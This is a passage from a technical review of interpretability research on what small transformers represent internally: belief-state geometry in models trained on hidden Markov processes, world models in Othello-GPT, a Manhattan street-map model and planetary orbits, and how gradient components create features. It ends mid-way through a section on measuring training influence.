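Shai and colleagues ran this experiment in 2024 on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. The tokens are therefore noisy evidence of a slowly changing state.

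An observer who has seen a single A gives state A a probability of 0.85. After "AB", the probabilities of states A, B and C are about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), and after "BA" they are (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so the order of the tokens matters. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Seeing an A maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself near the A corner, and B and C do the same at their corners. The next token makes copies of those copies, and after several tokens the possible beliefs form a fractal.

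The transformer had four layers, one attention head per layer, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of at most ten tokens. In its final residual stream, the linear map picked out a two-dimensional subspace where the activations traced the same fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. Two dimensions are enough because the three probabilities sum to one.

A regression with 64 inputs has some freedom to produce a desired shape, so Shai and colleagues checked the result in several ways. They repeated the fit at earlier training checkpoints and found that the fractal emerged gradually, with the error shrinking as the model's loss fell. This is evidence against the fractal coming from the architecture or the random starting weights. They also fitted the map on a random 20% of the data and tested it on the remaining 80%, repeating this a thousand times, and the error stayed close to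 that of the full fit. Finally, they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, so that the target was still a fractal but was unrelated to the inputs. The best linear map then sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

Results on Mess3 leave open whether a model represents anything beyond its next-token prediction. In this process, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.11 plus 0.66 times the belief in state A, and the same formula holds for B and C. A model that represented only these probabilities could therefore show the entire fractal. The fractal would not automatically appear even then, because the unembedding computes log-odds rather than probabilities from the final activation, but its presence would be little evidence that the model represents anything about later tokens.

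### Beliefs that the next token does not reveal

Elman's stream of bits, which Shai and colleagues call the Random-Random-XOR process, can settle the question. Each group of three bits has two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of the process's 36 belief states give the same odds for the next bit. For example, an observer who knows that a new group is about to start expects 0 and 1 equally, and so does an observer who has just seen the group's first bit. But only the second observer, after seeing the next bit, can predict the one after it with certainty.

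No single layer, including the final residual stream, contained these beliefs in linear form. Shai and colleagues recovered them by applying a linear map to the concatenated activations of all the layers. The distances between pairs of beliefs in the model's representation closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but poorly matched the distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). For Mess3, both matches were good, as expected when beliefs and next-token probabilities carry the same information.

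So this model kept distinctions that it didn't need for its next prediction. Their absence from the final layer fits the theory, because that layer serves only the next prediction. They were scattered across the earlier layers, which makes beliefs harder to find in practice, since a probe on one layer at a time would have missed them.

The evidence for Random-Random-XOR is also somewhat weaker than for Mess3. Joining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, while the process allows at most 512 different ten-bit contexts, compared with 59,049 for Mess3. Both differences make it easier for a regression to fit by chance, and the held-out and shuffled tests used Mess3.

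### How attention changes the update

A good linear fit leaves open how the model computes its beliefs. Bayes' rule works through a context one token at a time, and each new belief depends on the one before. An attention layer has no such chain. It handles all positions at once, and in the first layer each position can pass on only what follows from its own token. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the update becomes under this constraint:

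$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\pi\,T^{(z_s)}\,T^{\,d-s}}{\pi\,T^{(z_s)}\mathbf{1}}-\pi\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any token arrives, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. The matrix $T$, the sum of the tables for all tokens, moves the belief forward one step without a new observation. The fraction is the belief an observer would hold at position $d$ after seeing only the token at position $s$. The formula starts from $\pi$ and adds the change each token would cause on its own.

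In Mess3, if the machine moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, each step multiplies a token's contribution by $1-3x$. The table compares the two updates for $x=0.15$ and a machine that emits the token matching its state with probability 0.6. At this value of $x$, a token loses 45% of its remaining contribution at each step.

| Context | Exact belief in state A | Constrained belief in state A |
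|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AA | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| AB | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| a long run of A | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The constrained sum is close after two tokens, but it counts every further A as fresh evidence and ends up overconfident.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and examined the attention heads. The attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and shrank by a factor of about $1-3x$ per step. The vectors that a head carried over from earlier positions fell into three clusters, one for each token, and pointed towards the corners of a triangle. Their weighted sum produced a fractal that matched the constrained formula rather than the exact beliefs. The feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately, then transformed this fractal into the one for exact beliefs. They could describe the result of this last step but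 could not identify the rule that the layer follows.

The theory also predicts when one attention head will not be enough. If $x$ is above 1/3, the machine is less likely to stay in its current state than to move to any particular other state. An A one step back is then evidence against state A, and $1-3x$ is negative, so the contributions of earlier tokens should alternate in sign. A single head cannot produce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative. Models with one head predicted worse on such processes and recovered only part of the belief geometry. In models with two heads, the heads learned opposite vectors, so that one added and the other subtracted, which removed the limitation. This supports the theory better than a good fit alone would, because the number of heads needed follows from the source's transition probabilities.

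The formula matches the activations less closely when the tokens are very reliable or very unreliable indicators of the state. The embeddings at the first two positions also have the opposite sign from the one predicted, and nobody has explained why. A one-layer model is a special case, since deeper models can pass partly updated beliefs from layer to layer. Still, the experiments show that a transformer can represent a nearly exact belief at every position without computing it from the belief at the previous position.

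### Several hidden machines at once

Mess3 is a single machine with three states, whereas text has many properties that vary at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues ran five small machines side by side. Three were Mess3 processes with three output symbols each, and two were Bloch Walks with four symbols each. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate a Bloch Walk, but a vector of three numbers still records everything its past implies about its future. The five outputs can combine in 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 ways. Each combination had its own token, and a start marker brought the vocabulary to 433. Nothing in the data indicated that each of the 432 tokens stood for five separate symbols.

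A joint belief about the five machines takes 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take 10 in total. Linear maps recovered all five separate beliefs from the trained transformer, but they could do so under either option, because a belief about one machine is a sum of entries in the joint belief. Shai and colleagues therefore counted the directions in which the activations vary. Accounting for 95% of the variance would take 135 directions with joint beliefs and 10 with separate beliefs. The model's activations took about 100 before training and 11 afterwards.

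A model with 480 numbers in its residual stream gave much the same result as the original with 120, so lack of space does not seem to explain why the original didn't use the joint form. The beliefs about different machines also lay at nearly right angles to each other. Shai and colleagues measured this by varying the outputs of one machine while holding the other four fixed, then comparing the directions in which the activations moved. The separation starts before the first layer. The trained embedding matrix has about 12 important directions, as expected if it stored the five symbols separately, with two dimensions for each three-way choice and three for each four-way choice.

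Separate beliefs can work even when the machines aren't independent. In a second experiment, each machine's rules depended on the symbols emitted by the machines above it in a chain. Every token still revealed all five symbols, so an observer could account for one machine's influence on another without linking the beliefs about their hidden states. Separate beliefs therefore lost no information, and the model's representation again ended up with about ten dimensions.

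In a third experiment, each token had a probability $\varepsilon$ of being random. A genuine token is informative about all five machines and a random one about none, but the observer can't tell which kind has arrived. Beliefs about the machines therefore become correlated, and five separate beliefs are inadequate because they leave out the correlations. At every noise level tested, up to $\varepsilon=0.5$, the activations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, they stayed close to ten dimensions. With more noise, they slowly spread into more dimensions as training continued, and the loss kept falling.

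Shai and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers have a built-in tendency to represent the world in parts, even when this makes predictions somewhat less accurate. A more modest reading is that separate beliefs account for most of the possible improvement in prediction, so gradient descent learns them first and adds the correlations when little else is left to learn. Under either reading, counting dimensions could miss correlations that the model uses, because the count depends on how much the activations vary in each direction and the correlations could lie in a direction with little variance. As with Mess3, each machine's belief corresponds one-to-one with the odds for its next symbol, so the experiments compare two ways of storing that information and don't test whether the model also represents information that is useful only for predicting later symbols.

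### Agents that respond to each other

In those experiments influence ran in one direction at most, whereas Ehrlich and colleagues studied machines that respond to each other. Each machine is a minimal agent with a hidden memory, an incoming symbol and an outgoing symbol. In their main experiment, each agent's symbol selects the rules for the other's next move, and the model receives both symbols as one token. They proved that an observer can keep a separate belief about each agent without losing information, as long as the beliefs start independent. This is because each agent's next move depends only on its own memory and a symbol the observer has already seen, so the other agent's hidden memory gives no further information about that move.

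Linear probes recovered both beliefs from the trained model with an R² of at least 0.992. Such a score needs a baseline, because when the same group swapped the agents' roles as a control, a probe on the untrained model already reached at least 0.83. The sequences had only eight tokens, and a random network passes on enough information about them for a probe to reconstruct much of the belief. The error fell by a factor of 40 to 280 during training, which is better evidence of learning than the final score.

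Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the beliefs, which earlier studies of belief geometry had not done directly. In the part of the residual stream that held the belief about one agent, they replaced that belief with the one from a different sequence, leaving the rest of the stream unchanged. This moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to those that Bayes' rule gives for the edited pair of beliefs. A partial edit produced an intermediate prediction, as expected if the model computes its output from the belief rather than recalling a memorised response to each context. This kind of steering did not work well for some other processes, so the result does not hold for every belief that a probe can read.

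Separate beliefs need fewer dimensions than a joint belief, and the difference grows quickly with the number of agents. In a version of the game of telephone, two to five agents passed symbols around a ring. With five agents, separate beliefs require 40 dimensions and a joint belief requires 59,048. Joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 directions to account for 95% of the variance with three, four and five agents. The trained models needed far fewer, within one direction of the numbers for separate beliefs. Doubling the width of the residual stream made little difference.

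Ehrlich and colleagues found that removing one agent's symbols from the data can make the required representation more complicated. An observer who sees only one side of an exchange can no longer track the two beliefs separately, and in their example the exact belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22. Capturing 95% of the variance took 16 directions on average in transformers trained on the full exchange and 27 in those trained on one side.

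Separate beliefs in a model do not show that separate agents produced the data. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. This description is often no more compact, because the agents it requires are as complicated as the whole process. When several descriptions are compact, nobody yet knows which one a transformer will learn.

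### Recurrent networks

Experiments on recurrent networks can test whether the findings depend on transformers. Shai and colleagues cite a hackathon project by Keenan Pepper (2024), *RNNs Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Hidden States*, which found the belief geometry of both Mess3 and Random-Random-XOR in recurrent networks.

Shai and colleagues repeated the five-machine experiments on simple recurrent networks and on LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep. The results were more mixed. Linear maps recovered the beliefs about all five machines in every network. In narrow simple networks, ten directions accounted for 95% of the variance, as in the transformers. The variance spread over more directions in wider simple networks, and in LSTMs this began at smaller widths. The pattern was still closer to separate beliefs about each machine than to a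 joint belief about all five, but the number of directions seems to depend partly on the architecture.

### What carries over to language

All these experiments compare activations with a belief that researchers can calculate, but nobody can calculate such a belief for English text. The small transformers also had an easy task. Ehrlich and colleagues' models came within a few thousandths of the lowest possible loss, which is unknown for language.

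Text comes from many writers, and Shai and colleagues suggest treating each one as a separate machine. A model must then infer who is writing as well as what state that writer is in. In principle, this would predict how quickly a model adapts to a new writer within one context, but their experiments used a single source with fixed rules and did not test it.

Real language models provide some indirect support for the belief-state account. Shai and colleagues point to *Future Lens* (Pal and colleagues, 2023), which found that a single activation in a transformer trained on natural text carries information about several future tokens, and that the middle layers give the best predictions of the more distant ones. This agrees with the account, although many others would predict it too.

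The case for separate beliefs about separate parts may be stronger for language than for the toy processes, since a joint belief would be impossibly large. Shai and colleagues expect large models to be under extreme pressure to separate their beliefs, but two of the experiments above suggest caution. Text records only some of what its source does, like an exchange with one agent's symbols missing, and the parts of that source are unlikely to be independent given the words. The noise experiment suggests that a model might separate them anyway, as an approximation, and also store the most useful correlations between them, but this is still a conjecture for language models.

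The methods from these experiments transfer to language models more easily than the findings do. A probe on a language model needs an untrained model as its baseline, and it may need to read several layers together. Researchers can also look for contexts that give the same probabilities for the next token but lead to different continuations, as in Random-Random-XOR, even if they don't know the process that generated the data. Finding the beliefs would take a method that works without known targets, and Ehrlich and colleagues name this as the most important next step. Board games such as Othello fall between small random processes and natural language, because the moves and the rules together determine the true state of the board.

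## Experiments with board games, street maps and planetary orbits

A network trained only on lists of Othello moves might learn to represent the board, or it might rely on patterns in the lists without representing a board. Researchers disagree about which explanation fits language models, and they look for evidence in board games, street maps and planetary orbits, where they know the true state.

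### Two explanations for accurate prediction

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to their meaning. Bender and Koller had argued a year earlier that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside the text. A related view is that models predict well by using "surface statistics", which Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) as a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process that generates the sequence. If this view is right, a model should fail when its input departs from the patterns in its training data.

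The opposing view is that a model often predicts best by representing whatever produces the data. Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise, but its board has only 64 squares. A network that represented the contents of the squares and how each move changes them would have a world model, meaning a representation of a state and how it changes. It should predict well even in games unlike any in its training data.

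A network can also fall between these two extremes. It might track some parts of the state and use shortcuts for the rest, or track the state well only in familiar situations.

### Othello-GPT

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on the Othello board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times during a game.

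Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and the model was given no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

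They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network with random weights. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Its error stayed above 25% on the untrained network, so the probe alone could not account for the low error.

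To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers otherwise partly restored the original board. They then took as many of the model's top moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The edited model averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model judged against the same boards. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, for which the model could not have memorised continuations. The averages for those boards were 0.06 mistakes with the edit and 2.59 without it.

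*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model does represent the board linearly. It records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether the disc is black. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to that player ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"), and let $t$ be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when $m\times t=1$. A linear probe cannot compute this product, so it misses the colour even if both numbers are present, though it can still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that guessed the colours of the rest would be right about 75% of the time, which is what the paper's linear colour probe scored. A linear probe trained on the labels "mine", "yours"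 and "empty" reached 99.6%.

Editing also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream changed a disc's owner and left 0.10 mistakes per position, while adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 mistakes per position.

A high probe score can overstate how well a model tracks the board, because most discs keep their original colour for some time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a baseline that places every disc correctly but never flips one. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. So the model does represent the flips, although the two figures also imply that the baseline is right about most squares.

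Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the result to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied a model that learned to predict the next character in written records of chess games between people, rather than random Othello games. Linear probes could recover the positions of the pieces, and edits to this internal board changed the model's moves. Karvonen also found that the model estimates the players' skill, which the board doesn't show but which helps predict their moves.

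Othello-GPT's internal board explains only part of its behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model increasingly identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board, the reverse of the order they had expected. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the model's late-game predictions, which suggests that it uses both the board and some shortcuts. In 2024, researchers on LessWrong examined the model's internal computations and called them a "bag of heuristics".

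The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that these experiments support the claim that "LLMs build world models", and connected this to a limited form of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, but argues that calling this representation a world model does not establish any further kind of understanding. The experiments also do not refute Bender and Koller, because a text does not determine the things it describes in the way that the moves of an Othello game fully determine the board.

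### A model of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. A program that picks columns at random in Connect Four has no information about the board. Yet if the game had seven columns, each a thousand squares high, and was played until the board was full, the program would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns would rarely be full.

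Stricter tests use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about machines with a finite number of states. It implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. Causal states group histories similarly, but by the probabilities of the continuations instead of by which ones are possible.

The compression test takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 0.01. The distinction test takes two histories that end in different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences between the continuations the model allows that are real.

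Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route lists an origin, a destination and then a series of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

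| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models score very well in the first two columns. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places, but it usually treated two ways of reaching the same intersection as if they allowed different journeys from there. The random-walk model told different places apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test about half the time.

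Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not fit the real map. The reconstructed map had some streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the number of errors alone did not explain the distortions in the model's map.

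The failures also made the models worse at handling detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn the model rated least likely, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model produced valid routes much more often under these changes, but only 51% of its routes were valid when 75% of turns were replaced.

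On the same tests, the Othello model trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and it kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves. Li and colleagues' other model, trained on about 110,000 championship games, did badly on both tests and failed as soon as it faced forced moves. Random play exposes a model to many more kinds of position than expert play does, just as random walks cover more of a city than shortest routes.

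### What went wrong on the map

A model can produce bad routes because its internal map is wrong, or because it loses track of the taxi's position on an accurate map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations to find out which. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. Using the resulting directions, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

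Beckmann and colleagues then changed the taxi's location in the model's internal representation. They chose rides that were one turn from the destination, subtracted the direction representing the true intersection and added the direction for another intersection next to the same destination. The model chose the correct turn for the new location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8% when they used directions for random intersections. The model also represented the streets. When they put an intersection's direction into the model and then gave it a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of streets.

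This model has a good map and uses it. It makes errors because thousands of intersections share a small part of the residual stream, and their directions overlap. On a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and signals for other intersections interfere with it. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the impossible map.

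Beckmann and colleagues also dispute what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of histories they inspected, the model placed both histories at the correct shared intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the histories the same cut the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17. The failures came from errors the model made during the continuation.

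This explains much of the failure, but a map is still of limited use if the model keeps losing track of its location. There may also be other causes. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69.

The defence also applies only to the random-walk model. In the model trained on shortest routes, 12.7% of intersections could be identified with 90% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues' probe averaged 91% accuracy on a model of this kind, but an average over all the positions in a set of rides can be high even if the probe does badly at many intersections. Their original verdict therefore still looks right for the shortest-routes model, though that model did have a usable signal for the direction of the destination.

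Changing a network's shape can help it handle detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi task from adding layers and almost none from making them wider. Beckmann and colleagues tested a narrower network with the same 48 layers as the original random-walk model. It completed 77.5% of rides with forced detours, compared with 63.1% for the original, although its map was no better. Training the narrower network to predict its own next activation as well as the next token improved its representation of the streets.

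### The inductive bias probe

These tests all examine a model on the task it learned in training. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model learns a new task. A person who understands a game can use the board to learn a new rule from a few examples. A model that relies on the board should do the same, so how it generalises from little data should reveal which states it treats as alike. This tendency to generalise in one way rather than another is the model's inductive bias.

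Despite its name, the inductive bias probe does not read activations. For a world with a finite number of states, it works as follows:

1. Choose the world model to test, such as the Othello board, and a rule that gives the state for each input.
2. Assign 0 or 1 to every state at random, and make a small dataset of inputs labelled with their state's number.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the trained model on this dataset, and record its predictions for inputs that were not in it.
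4. Repeat with new random labels. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the state, the two scores are

$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)\ne\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big)$$

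R-IB is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if inputs in different states often get different predictions. A model that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, so both measures are needed. The published scores are rescaled so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 is perfect.

The simplest test world was a line of up to five positions, where each token means a step left, a step right or no movement. All the models predicted legal steps every time. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores fell as the line got longer, and transformers scored lower than recurrent networks and related designs throughout.

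On Othello, a transformer whose top move was legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer fine-tuned on the same small datasets scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training to predict Othello moves had not led the model to generalise according to the state of the board.

The same study contains evidence that the transformer trained on Othello had learned something useful. Vafa and colleagues also trained the models to predict which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer with Othello training was right 95.6% of the time, and the one without it 75.4%. Its low D-IB score probably has to do with the random labels used in that test. To score well on D-IB, a model has to treat boards that differ by a few discs as unrelated, but one that represents the board square by square would tend to give similar boards similar answers. The low R-IB is harder to explain,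 because any model that relies only on the board should give the same answer for two orders of moves that produce the same board. But activations also retain information about the order of the moves, and a model fine-tuned on 100 examples may learn to use that instead.

### Planets and forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that applies to much else besides. The force between a sun and a planet with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, at a distance $r$, is

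$$F=G\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems to see whether it would make the same step. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The inductive bias probe this time used outputs that depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. In this test, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

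They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. It did badly on our solar system after receiving 1% of the true forces. For a larger set of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. In one sample of systems, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, none of them Newton's. A simple method that received the true state recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

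A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a model cannot infer the mass from the positions, and it needs the mass to calculate the size of the force. This could make the task unfair, but Vafa and colleagues gave the model two true force values from every test system, which makes up for the missing mass. For our own solar system, they rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which means the planet's mass no longer matters. The predictions were still poor. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion, and again got a formula that was not Newton's.

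*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token with a random starting vector, so the vectors initially held no information about which intervals were close together. Even after training, a linear map recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents positions this imprecisely would struggle to compute distances, and even more to compute forces.

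Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The models' representations depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

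In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the sun always had the same mass, so a planet's position and velocity determine its whole ellipse. Conversely, the ellipse and the planet's position and direction of travel determine its velocity. Either description is enough to predict the orbit, so training on prediction does not favour Newton's. The longer context even gave better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe, so nobody yet knows whether their Newtonian model would learn the law of gravitation from a few examples.

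### How both sets of findings can hold

The probes and edits show that the board state can be decoded from Othello-GPT and that the model uses it, at least in the positions the researchers chose. This is hard to explain if the model learned only a list of correlations between moves. But the results do not show that the model relies on the board state in every situation, or that it would use it to learn another task. Vafa and colleagues tested for these stronger properties, which a model can lack even when a board or map can be decoded from it perfectly.

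Their tests have the opposite weakness. They use only a model's outputs, so they can show that something is wrong but not what. This matters for the taxi model, because Beckmann and colleagues found that the impossible map came largely from errors in tracking position on a good map.

The training data mattered most in these experiments. Models trained on random walks and random games learned much more coherent world models than those trained on efficient routes and expert play. This is a reason to be cautious about language models, since people write with a purpose and their texts cover only a small part of what someone could say. It is also a reason to test models on unusual inputs. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built from ten million games, checks whether models can reconstruct the exact chess position both after normal play and after random legal moves.

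The models also tend to confuse states that allow the same next moves. In the Othello experiments of 2025, models were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The taxi model likewise uses similar directions in its activation space to represent intersections that allow the same turns, so confusing them often causes no immediate error. These models represent the state most reliably where it affects the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace this to the signals that reach each representation during training.

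## Studies of training: which learning signal creates a representation, and when

Othello-GPT represents many discs that do not affect which moves are legal next, although it is trained only to predict the next move. Rofin and colleagues call a property useless for next-token prediction if an optimal predictor of the next token does not need it. Belief-state theory gives a reason for a model to represent such properties anyway, since a disc that is irrelevant now may matter three moves later. But training changes a model's weights only through the gradient of the loss, so some part of that gradient must have produced the representation.

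### Three parts of the gradient

Consider the vector that a model holds at layer $k$ and position $i$, such as the one at "sat" in "the cat sat on the". Let $L_j$ be the loss on the token that follows position $j$. Rofin and colleagues compute the gradient of each loss twice, once normally and once while treating this one vector as a constant, which they write as $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ (for "stop-gradient"). The difference between the two is the part of the gradient that passes through the vector. The full gradient then splits into three parts:

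$$\nabla L=\underbrace{\nabla L_i-\nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{direct learning}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla L_j-\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\big)}_{\text{pre-caching}}+\underbrace{\sum_j\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{circuit sharing}}$$

The stop-gradient terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the whole.

In "sat on the mat", direct learning improves the vector at "sat" because that vector helps predict the next word, "on". In pre-caching, the loss on a later word, such as "mat", affects the vector at "sat" through the attention heads that read from it. Circuit sharing occurs because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If whether the subject is singular or plural helps predict a verb at one position, training strengthens the weights that compute this feature, and those weights then compute it at other positions too, even where it doesn't help prediction.

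### Training without pre-caching or circuit sharing

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced myopic training, a way to remove pre-caching. The model still reads from earlier positions when it predicts, but the gradient computation treats the keys and values from those positions as constants, so the loss on "mat" no longer adjusts the vector at "sat".

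Rofin and colleagues removed circuit sharing by using one set of weights up to a chosen position and a separate set after it. Later positions still attend to earlier ones, so later losses can train the first set through attention. If training is also myopic, nothing after the chosen position affects the first set.

Both ablations were tested on two artificial tasks with two-layer transformers. In Majority, a sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three and continues with ten draws from whichever tokens were most frequent in the first half. In Conditioned Majority, the second half is drawn from the tokens that most often came right after A. The first task requires the model to track the most frequent token so far, and the second to register whether the preceding token is A. Neither property helps predict the next token during the first half, where every token is random.

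Probes recovered these properties from the first half least reliably when both pre-caching and circuit sharing were ablated. All the models solved Majority with at least 96% accuracy. On Conditioned Majority, with or without shared weights, models with pre-caching reached at least 99% and myopic models only 76%. In this task, one layer has to mark the tokens that follow an A before the next layer can count them. The mark does not help predict the next token at the position where the model makes it, so without pre-caching no part of the gradient trains the model to make it.

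### Measuring influence in an ordinary training run

An ablation changes the model under study. Rofin and colleagues therefore also devised a measure of how much each part of the gradient contributes to a representation during normal training. They train a model, fit a linear probe to the finished version and take the probe's direction $w$ as the feature. They then repeat the training from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. At each step they compare the current reading along $w$ with the final model's reading for the same input:

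$$R=\tfrac12\big(w\cdot r_{\text{now}}-w\cdot r_{\text{final}}\big)^2$$

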